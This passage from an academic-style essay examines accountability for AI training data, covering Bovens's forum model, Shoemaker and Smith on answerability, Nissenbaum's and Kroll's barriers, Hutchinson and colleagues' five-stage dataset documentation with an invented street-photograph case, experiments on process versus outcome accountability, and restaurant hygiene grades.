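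Her objection is weaker where a law exists. Bovens's condition is that the actor is obliged, or feels obliged, so a company that breaks a disclosure law still meets it because the law still obliges the company. The objection is stronger in her factory example, where the obligation would consist entirely of a shared expectation. It may be best to say that the residents have a claim to an explanation but the company is not yet accountable to them. That keeps the test usable and allows for the change that Johnson describes. Many demands about training data are likewise claims on companies that are not yet accountable to the people making them.

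Accountability does not strictly require openness to the public either. The regulator in the private hearing could inspect a dataset in confidence, question the developer and fine it without outsiders learning anything. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator, which is a good reason to want some publicity even where a forum has real powers.

### Conduct, outcomes and luck

Even a forum that has the information and powers it needs must decide whether to judge what the developer did or what happened as a result.

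One developer licenses a collection of medical notes from a hospital archive, which promises that it has removed the patients' names. The developer checks by running software that searches for names and having its staff read 5,000 notes. These checks miss a few notes in which a clerk typed the name in the wrong field, and after release the model gives a user one patient's address and diagnosis. Another developer downloads a similar collection from an anonymous website and checks nothing. The notes are full of names, but by chance nobody types a request that makes the model reveal one.

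When a careful developer's system causes harm and a careless developer's does not, a forum that judges outcomes punishes only the careful developer. A forum that judges conduct would punish the careless one instead, provided it finds out what each developer did.

That proviso is the main argument for judging outcomes. A forum usually sees results more easily than behaviour, and actors can produce paperwork to satisfy an inspector. Fox reports that schools are especially prone to such "tick-the-box" compliance. The developer's care also doesn't make the patient any better off. But results often depend on things outside the actor's control. Fox gives the example of teachers whose superiors judge them by test scores, which inequalities inside and outside the school also affect.

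Suppose a forum judges 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones by results, and that models from 2% of the careful developers and 20% of the careless ones leak a patient's details. Careless developers would account for 20 of the 22 leaks, or about 91%, so a leak would be strong evidence of carelessness. The absence of a leak would be only weak evidence of care, because 80 of the 178 developers without one, or 45%, would be careless. If the leak rate among careful developers were 10%, they would account for 10 of the 30 leaks, and a forum that punished every leak would be wrong a third of the time.

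Outcomes are useful as evidence, and a leak is a good reason to open an inquiry, but the forum should judge the developer's conduct. Bovens's definition allows for this, since an account of conduct can include data about outcomes. A law may still require a careful developer to compensate a patient whose data leaked, without blaming the developer. A forum that acts only after harm will never question a careless developer whose model happens not to leak, so it also has to inspect some developers that nobody has complained about.

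Judging outcomes also suits training data poorly because people can learn little from a model's output about how the developer acquired its books or paid its labellers. A developer can train a model to refuse to recite books, which makes the outcome look better without changing how the developer obtained them. Lindberg warns that strong accountability can lead agents to choose what is easy to sell over what is right, and a developer that answers only for visible results has that incentive.

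These arguments concern what a forum can fairly blame an actor for, a question moral philosophers have debated under some of the same names. They do not settle which standard leads people to make better decisions, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

### Answerability in moral philosophy

Philosophers who write about responsibility mostly focus on individuals and ask what makes it appropriate to blame them. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a full theory needs three separate conceptions of responsibility. An attitude or action is attributable to a person if it reflects who that person is, which makes it fair to call them cruel or generous, for example. A person is answerable for something if others can assess the reasons the person took to justify it. A person is accountable if others may hold them to account for flouting the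 basic demands of a relationship. For Shoemaker, this means imposing a sanction, which can be as mild as expressing resentment.

Shoemaker thinks that someone can be responsible in one of three ways (attributability, answerability and accountability) and not in another. For example, a mother may go on loving a son who is a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reflects something about her, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because she doesn't love him for reasons. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for others.

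Shoemaker uses two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from accountability. In one, George ignores Martha's hints every anniversary and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed and gives up hoping. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable in the first story for disappointing her, and accountable in the second for breaking a basic demand of the marriage.

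Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker, defends a single notion of responsibility. She holds that people are morally responsible for whatever reflects their own judgements about reasons, because it makes sense to ask them to justify those things. It makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height or heartbeat. In Smith's view, what Shoemaker calls attributability is either answerability or no responsibility at all. If someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, and then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, the critic takes the word back, because the disorder explains Joe's behaviour and he isn't answerable for it. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, such as the years she has shared with her son, but admits that she cannot prove it.

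In her reply, Smith changes the carnation story so that Martha finally loses patience and asks George, with evident resentment, why he bothers. George has done the same thing as before, so Smith asks how Martha's outburst could make him accountable if he was merely answerable when she kept quiet. She concludes that the two stories differ in how serious his failure is, and that accountability is answerability where someone has violated a specific obligation to others.

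Smith seems right that a stronger reaction cannot change what George is responsible for, but that does not show that institutional accountability is also just answerability. She explains when a demand for reasons makes sense, and she says that a person can be open to such a demand "in principle" even if nobody is in a position to make it. In public administration, by contrast, answerability is an obligation to someone entitled to ask. Smith also sets legal punishment aside, as something that may have further conditions.

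Shoemaker's distinction fits the institutional vocabulary more closely because he connects accountability with sanctions. But his sanctions are reactions to a wrong, whereas Bovens asks what a forum could do before anyone knows whether a wrong occurred. Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that the deepest disagreement among theorists of responsibility is over the role of deserved harm. The dispute over sanctions in public administration is also partly about deserved harm, although a fine can also be justified because it makes the next company account for its conduct.

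The philosophical debate therefore does not support using "accountability" and "answerability" interchangeably for institutions, though it does explain why the words are easy to confuse. A developer that copied a novel had reasons for doing so, and if Smith's account extends to companies, the novelist can sensibly demand to hear them even if no law entitles her to an answer. The developer becomes accountable only when the novelist, a court or a regulator can require it to give those reasons and can act if it refuses.

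## How the model was applied to datasets

In computing, it is often hard to find anyone who must answer for a failure. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that computer systems cause. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also found in government. Designers, programmers, testers and managers all shape a program, so none of them seems to have caused its failure. People also treat bugs as inevitable, so an error no longer looks like somebody's mistake, and they blame the computer itself. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for the damage those products do.

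Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, restated the barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. The paper, which Nissenbaum co-authored, combined the moral philosophy behind the 1996 essay with Bovens's actors and forums. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), reprints the argument and explains what each barrier hides. Many hands obscure who caused a harm, talk of bugs obscures the fault in an error, and blaming the computer obscures the people who could answer for it. Ownership without liability separates accountability from blame.

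A face-recognition system might misidentify dark-skinned women far more often than white men. The developer can call this an error rate, which every statistical system has, and nobody then asks whether someone chose the training photographs carelessly. The other barriers can appear in the same case. A contractor may have scraped the photographs, the police officers using the system may blame the algorithm, and the sales contract may rule out compensation.

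Scholars read Nissenbaum differently on how much blame accountability requires. Cooper's thesis describes her accountable actors as stepping forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reads her more broadly, so that someone can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being responsible for it. The broader reading suits training data better, because a developer may have to answer for work that its suppliers did.

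### Answering for outcomes

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll begins his account of the subject with the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after takeoff, the backup copy of a piece of software crashed when it tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The active copy, running the same computation, crashed almost immediately afterwards. The rocket then steered by bad data, veered off course and destroyed itself and its satellites, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 needed that part of it only on the ground.

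Kroll (2020) writes in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that programmers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have exposed the problem, but each group attended to its own part of the project. Nobody held any of them directly responsible. Because the European Space Agency was clearly liable for the loss, Kroll uses the case to show that liability can be clear while accountability is missing. He concedes that the agency could blame the development organisation as a whole, and that this changed how its engineers worked.

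Kroll defines accountability as a relationship focused on answerability, in which one party is accountable to another for certain outcomes in certain contexts. Accountability depends on records of how people made a system and how it behaved. These records do little if people ignore them or never see them, and a forum also needs some assurance that they are true. Kroll's example is a computerised lottery. The rule is easy to publish and program, but an operator could run the draw a million times in private and announce whichever result it preferred. Reading the code would not expose this. Similarly, a developer could publish its program for removing personal details from training data, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether it had run that program on the data used to train its model.

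Work on datasets starts from a phrase very close to Kroll's definition. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) quote a description of accountability as "fundamentally about answerability of actors for outcomes". They credit it to a tutorial that Nitin Kohli, Renata Barreto and Kroll gave in February 2018 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. As its title suggests, the tutorial, "A Shared Lexicon for Research and Practice in Human-Centered Software Systems", tried to get different fields to use the same words in the same way. That December, in *Common Pitfalls for Studying the Human Side of Machine Learning*, Kroll, Kohli and Mulligan (2018) warned another conference that researchers use terms such as accountability to mean different things and then argue unnecessarily.

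Kroll thinks moral blame requires both a causal link to the event and some fault in what the actor did. On his view, a bad outcome gives the forum a reason to ask questions but is not enough to justify blame. So although "outcomes" could suggest that a forum should judge developers by results, he would not have it blame a careful developer who was unlucky.

### From algorithms to datasets

Bovens's model reached this field largely through a literature review, Wieringa's *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020). Wieringa collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018 and used Bovens's definition to organise their discussion of actors, forums, accounts and consequences. Wieringa calls accountability algorithmic when the actor has to explain or justify an algorithmic system. The actor is still a person or an organisation, not the algorithm. *Hey SyRI, tell me about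 algorithmic accountability* applies this definition to a court case over a Dutch government system.

Later writers added data to the list of subjects. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for instance, uses Bovens's elements and includes the data developers used among the things they should be able to explain to a court, supervisor or auditor. Hutchinson and colleagues at Google had already made the dataset the main subject.

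Another of Kroll's examples shows why a dataset might need an account of its own. Researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were most likely to die, and the models rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Doctors objected, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had been automatically sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. The data was accurate, but only someone who knew the hospital's rule could interpret it.

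Hutchinson and colleagues compare datasets to infrastructure because many systems depend on a dataset and connect to it through a standard interface, as they do with a network. A dataset also shapes what people can learn, because whoever builds it decides what to count and which categories to use. People tend to take infrastructure for granted until it breaks, and they give little credit to those who maintain it. Machine-learning researchers compete on benchmark datasets and describe their models in detail, but treat the data as a fixed resource that needs no explanation. Poor documentation further lowers the standing of data work. As a result, problems stay hidden for years. ImageNet, a widely used image collection, dates from the late 2000s, but researchers identified some of its faults only in 2019.

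If datasets are infrastructure, then making one is a kind of engineering. People build a dataset for a purpose and should judge it against that purpose. It is also a simplified model of reality, and can mislead its users as any model can. Hutchinson and colleagues borrow a rule from structural engineering and advise people to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". They also apply Nissenbaum's barriers to data:

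| Barrier | How it appears with datasets | What Hutchinson and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Responsibilities are unclear, data comes from third parties or the open web, and the labellers may be unknown | Split the work into stages, each with an owner and documents |
| Bugs | Nobody has stated what the data should be like, and it may contain unforeseen problems | State intentions, consult a range of stakeholders and test for possible harms |
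| Blaming the computer | People blame "the data", especially if it came from system logs or other models | Record how people made the data and justify the choice of source |
| Ownership without liability | Outside the paper's scope | None |

The third row is the most distinctive. A developer that says its model is unfair because "the data was biased" is using the data as a new scapegoat, since somebody chose that data.

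### Five stages and their documents

Hutchinson and colleagues take Wieringa's version of the three phases and concentrate on the information phase. They want to know which actors should provide information about a dataset, and what information would make discussion and consequences possible. Their answer comes from software engineering, where teams already write documents at each stage of a project. They divide the making of a dataset into five stages, which teams may repeat as circumstances change:

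| Stage | Document | Main questions | Key roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Requirements specification | Is data needed, by whom and for what uses? What properties should it have? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
| Design | Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team meet the requirements, and with what trade-offs and assumptions? | Design owner, subject experts, reviewer |
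| Implementation | Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and why in that way? What unforeseen circumstances arose? | Implementation owner, people who create or label the data |
| Testing | Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | How will people detect outdated data and fix errors? How can someone step in by hand? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

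The requirements specification states what the team needs and why, and the design document states how the team will get it. In programming, a requirement might be that a function return a sorted list, while the choice of sorting method is part of the design. Hutchinson and colleagues insist that the requirements come first because teams like to start collecting data immediately, and because stakeholders may adjust the requirements to fit a dataset they already have. The specification should also list unsuitable uses of the data and explain how the team resolved conflicts between stakeholders.

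The diary resembles the comments that programmers leave in code. Digital traces usually show what people did, so the diary is mainly useful for explaining why they did it. A team can also track decisions in the issue-tracking software that programmers use, and block each decision until someone has justified it there.

In testing, the team first checks the dataset against the specification, ideally with a clear pass or fail for each requirement. An adversarial tester then looks for harm that nobody foresaw, such as leaks of private information, hidden stereotypes or ways for criminals to use the data. The maintenance plan covers errors, changes in the world and problems that the team can prevent. Hutchinson and colleagues think an organisation shouldn't create a dataset if it can't afford to maintain it and can't accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained. Nobody can delete every copy once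 the data is in circulation, so they recommend tight control over sharing wherever people may need to contest what a dataset contains.

### Fifty thousand street photographs

An invented company wants to train software that warns drivers about pedestrians. In March the requirements owner consults drivers and a road-safety charity, then writes that the company needs 50,000 street photographs. At least 7,500 (15%) must be night scenes, because about 15% of the journeys made with the software will be after dark. Some must show rain. She lists identifying individuals as an unintended use. A reviewer signs the specification.

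The design owner finds two existing collections but rejects both because their pictures were almost all taken in daytime. He plans to send photographers to ten northern cities and schedule 7,500 of the pictures between 8 p.m. and midnight. It is dark by eight in March, so he defines a night scene as one photographed after 8 p.m., and the reviewer sees no problem with this.

Negotiations with the photographers then take ten weeks longer than he expected, and work begins in June. On 9 June the implementation owner writes in her diary that one photographer has told her it is still light at 10 p.m. She carries on because she is collecting pictures taken after 8 p.m., as the design document asks.

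In August a data scientist tests the finished dataset. According to the cameras' clocks, 7,500 pictures date from after 8 p.m., which is exactly 15% of the dataset, so a test based on the clock would pass. She looks at the pictures and finds that only 3,000 of them, or 6% of the dataset, show a street in the dark. The other 4,500 show streets in evening sunlight. Her report lists rain as an untested requirement because nobody labelled the weather. An adversarial tester adds that number plates are legible in many pictures, so someone could use the data to trace people.

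The reviewer now has four documents and calls in their owners. She asks the requirements owner whether 6% might be enough, and hears about the journeys after dark. She asks the design owner why he defined night by the clock, and he replies that the definition was correct for March. She asks the implementation owner whom she told about the light on 9 June, and learns that she told nobody. The testing report shows that the dataset was short of night scenes, but the reviewer needs the diary to learn that the company could have corrected the mistake in June, and that each person had done their own part and assumed someone else was watching the rest, much as the Ariane engineers had.

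The head of the software team suggests lowering the requirement to 5%. The specification includes a log of changes, so anyone who read it later would see that the company had lowered the figure after the dataset failed. The reviewer refuses, and she blocks the release until the team has enough night scenes. There are three ways to reach 15%:

- The team could discard daytime pictures. The 3,000 night scenes would be 15% of a set of 20,000, so it would have to throw away 30,000 pictures.
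- It could add night scenes to the existing set. It would need 5,295 of them, not 4,500, because each addition also enlarges the total (8,295 out of 55,295 is just over 15%).
- It could replace the 4,500 sunny evening pictures with 4,500 taken in the dark, which keeps the set at 50,000.

She chooses the third, has the design owner redefine night as starting an hour after sunset, and requires the team to blur the number plates. The company releases the dataset in November.

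This case includes all three phases. The owners wrote accounts, the reviewer questioned them, and blocking the release delayed the company by three months. But the reviewer could block the release only because the company had given her that power. If the head of software could have overruled her, the same documents would have recorded the problem without correcting it.

### One datasheet or five documents

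An earlier, simpler proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, recommends that the creators of a dataset answer a set of questions about it in a single document. The questions cover motivation, composition, the collection process, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The paper advises creators to read all the questions before collecting data, so that they spot problems early, and to answer each group at the relevant stage. Gebru and colleagues did not intend the questions as a checklist, and tell creators to skip any that do not apply.

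Both proposals are therefore meant to make people think before they collect data. The main difference is that a datasheet mainly helps people deciding whether to use a dataset, while the five documents also help the people building it and whoever reviews their work. A buyer who read an honest datasheet for the street photographs would learn that 6% of them are night scenes, and could decide that this was too few. The buyer would not necessarily learn that the company had wanted 15%, or that an employee had noticed the problem in June.

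The requirements specification gives the forum a standard to judge against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes such standards a separate element of accountability, alongside the actor, the forum, the process of explanation and the consequences. A company that writes its own standards can make them easy to meet, but a standard with a date and an owner is harder to change quietly, and a reviewer can ask why it was set so low.

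Gaps in existing documentation support the case for keeping records as the work proceeds. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapted the questions for machine translation experts describing datasets that other people had made. Those experts rarely know much about how the data was collected and processed, so most could not say whether this might affect future uses. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar gap in public collections. Documentation was most complete on a dataset's uses and motivation, and least complete on collection and processing, where information was frequently missing altogether. A forum would need that information to judge the creators' conduct. These findings do not show that the five documents would close the gap, since creators who skip a page of questions may also skip a diary.

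### Accounts written in advance

Bovens limits accountability to past conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places it after the event, although a forum may monitor actors while they work. But Hutchinson and colleagues want accounts from before, during and after the collection and labelling of data. In March the street-photograph company had no dataset, so it is unclear what its requirements owner could have been accountable for.

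Much of the conflict disappears if one separates writing an account from answering for it. The owner writes the specification in March but answers for it in August, when the reviewer compares it with the result. An early review can also look back, because the design owner has already rejected two existing datasets and chosen a definition of night when the reviewer reads the design document. Advance approval, in which the reviewer signs a plan that nobody has yet carried out, remains a borderline case, like that of Bovens's minister on her way to Brussels.

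Kroll gives a reason to want both kinds of check that engineers have long relied on, guaranteeing in advance that a system follows a stated rule and keeping records so that someone can audit it afterwards. The first is better where the rule is clear. Engineers need to know how much weight a bridge can bear before they build it, for example. It works badly where people have to interpret the rule case by case, as when they decide whether consent to the use of personal data is "informed" or whether copying counts as fair use under copyright law, two of Kroll's examples. Both questions arise constantly with training data. Before release, a developer can test whether a dataset meets a requirement of 15% night scenes, but it cannot run a test for fair use. It can only record what it copied and why, so that a court can decide.

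Records made at the time are also more credible than explanations constructed later. Hutchinson and colleagues contrast deliberate planning with the justifications that teams sometimes give after assembling a dataset hastily. If the implementation owner had written her diary in August, she might not have mentioned the conversation of 9 June.

### The missing forum

Hutchinson and colleagues call visibility and clear ownership necessary but not sufficient for accountability, and they discuss who receives the documents much less than who writes them. They cover the deliberation phase briefly, presenting audits as one type of deliberation and also recommending reviews of every stage. For audits, they rely on the framework for auditing inside a company in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which four of the same researchers helped to write. In this framework,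 auditors define the scope, map the system, gather documents and analyse them in light of the organisation's own policies and commitments.

In this arrangement the company supplies the actor, the forum and the standard. This can still be accountability in the narrow sense, because an employee can answer to a reviewer who has real powers, but it does not make the company accountable to anyone else. A pedestrian whose face appears in the street photographs has no right to see the specification or to ask why the company did not blur faces as well as number plates.

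Elsewhere in the paper, Hutchinson and colleagues suggest public hearings, focus groups and involving randomly chosen citizens in planning, and they hope that better documents will help people contest a dataset. But consultation only lets people speak before a decision, and people can contest a dataset only if someone has to respond. Under the framework, no outsider can demand the documents. Laws now require some developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary is much less detailed than these five documents.

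The paper gives the consequences phase one sentence, and a footnote puts liability outside its scope. This is a reasonable limit for a paper about documentation, but it leaves out a large part of a developer's motives. Kroll thinks liability cannot replace accountability but can encourage it, because a financial cost for breaching a duty gives an actor a reason to remain answerable. Liability can also discourage accountability. If the warning software fails to detect a pedestrian one night, the diary entry of 9 June becomes evidence that the company knew its data was poor, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against keeping a diary at all. The documents would be most useful to a court in the cases where the company had most reason not to write them. A company would have less reason to avoid keeping such records if a rule required them and treated missing ones as a fault.

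Nissenbaum's fourth barrier therefore matters most for today's large developers, who defend their choice of data as a trade secret. More recent work puts back some of what Hutchinson and colleagues left out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats records as support for identifiable actors, ways of questioning them, and possible consequences. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) connects records of how people built a system to the goals of those who govern it.

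The framework is also difficult to apply at scale. It fits a dataset that a team commissions for a known purpose, such as the street photographs, but a developer that trains a general-purpose model on trillions of tokens of web text cannot explain how each page came to exist or list every use in advance. It can still document its own decisions, which it ought to answer for in any case, such as which crawls it downloaded, which sites it excluded and what its filters removed.

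Hutchinson and colleagues offer arguments and templates for documenting data but do not test them, and they call for more empirical evaluation of its costs and benefits. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026), from a November 2024 meeting supported by the US National Science Foundation, still lists how to translate accountability structures into software design as a subject for further research. Much of the case for documentation also rests on the belief that people take more care over a decision when they expect to explain it. Kroll makes a version of this claim about public documents. He thinks they work largely because writing them forces an organisation to consider how to develop systems that it can present in the best possible light. An organisation can do that by building a better system or by describing its existing one more flatteringly.

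## Experiments on people who must answer for their decisions

Psychologists have tested for about half a century whether people decide more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 such experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and found many benefits for individual decisions as well as some harms. In an earlier and very influential review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) asked when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes the errors worse.

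Lerner and Tetlock define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. This is looser than Bovens's definition because it depends only on what the actor expects, so an experimenter can create accountability with a sentence of instructions, even if nobody later asks the participant to justify anything. In a typical experiment, researchers give everyone the same task, tell a randomly chosen group that they will have to justify their answers, and compare that group's results with everyone else's.

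Telling participants that they will be held accountable can convey several things at once. Lerner and Tetlock list four: somebody will observe them, their names will be attached to their answers, somebody will evaluate them, and they will have to give reasons. If the accountable group does better, it is often hard to tell which of these caused the improvement.

### Timing and the audience's views

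In 1983 Tetlock asked 72 people to judge whether a man was guilty of murder. They read the same evidence for and against him in different orders. People who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this bias and remembered more of the evidence. Learning this only after reading did not help, since by then people had already formed their impression.

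In 1989, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a broader theory that predicts three responses to accountability, and their results supported all three. People who know their audience's view and have not committed themselves take the easy course and move towards it. Uncommitted people who do not know the audience's view try to anticipate objections from several sides, which the researchers call pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves put most of their effort into defending what they said.

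Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is more interested in the reasoning than in a particular result, is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

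Accountability can make careful people less accurate. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from useful information, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant personal details. Participants who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to all the information, and the irrelevant details distorted their predictions more. Hall (2015) lists other harms from the literature, such as more stereotyping by age.

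People in business often know the views of those they answer to. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting about advertising copy with the staff of several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

A disclosure template raises a similar concern, because it tells a company in advance what the forum wants to see. In *Accountable for What?*, Aleksovska (2021) tested a version of this problem in two experiments on civil servants' decision-making. She expected that answering for specific rules would make decisions more impartial but less thorough, and that answering for general standards would make them more thorough but less impartial. She found tentative evidence that general standards prompt more effort, but none that specific rules make people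 more impartial. The theory is a reason to worry about templates, but this evidence is too weak to show whether the worry is justified.

### Answering for the process or the result

The early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, over outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to estimate other people's attitudes and state how confident they were. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in their review, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, that those who had to answer for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance.

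Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Most of the experiments did not tell the process group which procedures the evaluator preferred, and Tetlock's theory predicts careful thought when people do not know their audience's views. Real employers usually have approved procedures, which employees can follow without thinking. Most process groups also expected an interview about their reasoning, while in several experiments the outcome group was offered only a bonus for accuracy. The interview may have made participants feel that the researchers valued their views, so the experiments may partly have measured the effect of respectful treatment.

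The effect of accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made a judgement from several pieces of information. Process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability when each piece counted separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Hoffmann and colleagues (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit from having people justify how they reached their judgements.

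The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people for ten months as they estimated the chances of up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them received 90 minutes of training in forecasting. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups:

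- The outcome group answered only for accuracy.
- The process group answered for how well they forecast. Half of their score came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.
- The hybrid group answered for both in equal measure.

The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead grew as the tournament went on. For individual forecasters, the average difference between outcome and process accountability was small, at 0.018.

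The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Its written reasons persuaded readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes usually made forecasts more accurate, and they helped about equally whichever group wrote the reasons.

Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse, with a score of 0.41 against 0.28 for a comparable outcome group. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the two groups differently and did not match them well. The unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback, so they may have done worse because they could not learn from their mistakes. Feedback may also explain part of the main result, since the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, while the process group got its scores monthly.

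Forecasting also suits outcome accountability unusually well, because every question has a clear answer within months. A court may take years to decide whether a developer should have trained on a collection of novels, and many choices about data never receive a verdict. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold when people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. Process accountability with some checks on results therefore seems the better choice for training data, though the experiments support it only indirectly.

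People's choice between outcome and process accountability may also depend on how much they trust those being judged. Patil and colleagues describe a field study in which managers who distrusted the people under scrutiny were more likely to support outcome accountability. American conservatives were more likely to want strict outcome accountability for public school teachers, and liberals for corporate managers who apply equal-opportunity laws. When both groups learned that people had manipulated the results, they tended to blame the system if they trusted those people, and the people themselves if they did not. Likewise, a preference for judging AI companies purely by results, or purely by procedures, may reflect how much someone trusts those companies.

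### Reports, questions and penalties

Few of these experiments separate the three phases of accountability. The interviews in the process experiments combined a duty to report with the prospect of questions, and the tournament mainly varied what people's scores depended on, which belongs to the consequences phase. Two other experiments come closer to isolating one phase.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted Tetlock's murder case for Dutch professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half of which suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it. They then judged how likely this was. In the first two experiments, with 86 students and 77 regulators, some participants read a notice that somebody would assess their judgements. The notice had no effect, and some participants had missed or ignored it.

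The third experiment involved 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain their judgement face to face to peers and professors. This group recalled more facts correctly and made fewer mistakes than the others, but did not weigh the arguments against each other more often. The two kinds of accountability were tested on different participants, so the results do not prove that expecting questions works better than expecting a silent assessment. However, they show that a formal notice of accountability can fail because people pay no attention to it.

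An experiment at the University of Turku in Finland tested the effects of justification and punishment separately. The 216 participants played in groups of three. Two "senders" each had 12 points and could give some of them to a "responder", and the experimenters tripled whatever they gave. The responder then decided how much to return to each sender. In some versions the responder had to write the senders a justification, and in some the senders could pay to reduce the responder's earnings. The responder is the actor here, and the senders are the forum.

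| Version of the game | Average points each sender gave | Average points each sender got back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.70 | 8.00 |
| Punishment only | 6.20 | 9.06 |
| Justification only | 6.89 | 9.82 |
| Both | 7.33 | 11.73 |

The averages rise in the order one might expect, but over all six rounds the differences could easily be due to chance. In the first round, the effect of justification was close to statistically significant, while the effect of punishment was not.

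When senders had no power to punish, some responders wrote that they had kept points for themselves. When senders could punish, nobody gave a selfish reason. Yet responders' reasons matched their actions in only 55% of the cases that the researchers could compare, down from 67% without punishment. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests that a penalty can make an account more acceptable without making it more honest. On average, senders punished mismatched accounts more heavily than matching ones, and responders who wrote nothing most heavily of all.

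People may also respond to accountability when no penalty is possible. Schillemans and Aleksovska presented administrative leaders in Denmark with different arrangements for accountability without punishment and analysed 761 of their decisions. Outside incentives, together with the leaders' relationship with the people they answered to, best explained these decisions. This fits Lindberg's view that a forum can matter without the power to punish bad conduct, although the actor must have some relationship with the forum.

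### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Laboratory experiments don't show what happens when a law makes thousands of businesses disclose information to the public. The best-known test of this began in 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades and restaurants displayed an A, B or C from their health inspection in the window. Customers see the card, like a nutrition label, while they are deciding what to buy.

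In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards, and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. By comparing hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, they estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner. Scholars and policymakers often cited the result as evidence that simple, compulsory disclosure works.

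Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, challenged the usefulness of restaurant hygiene grades in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A, so customers learned very little from the grade. In New York, a good score did not reliably predict a clean restaurant at the next inspection, and inspectors had to spend time on grade disputes that they could have spent on more dangerous kitchens.

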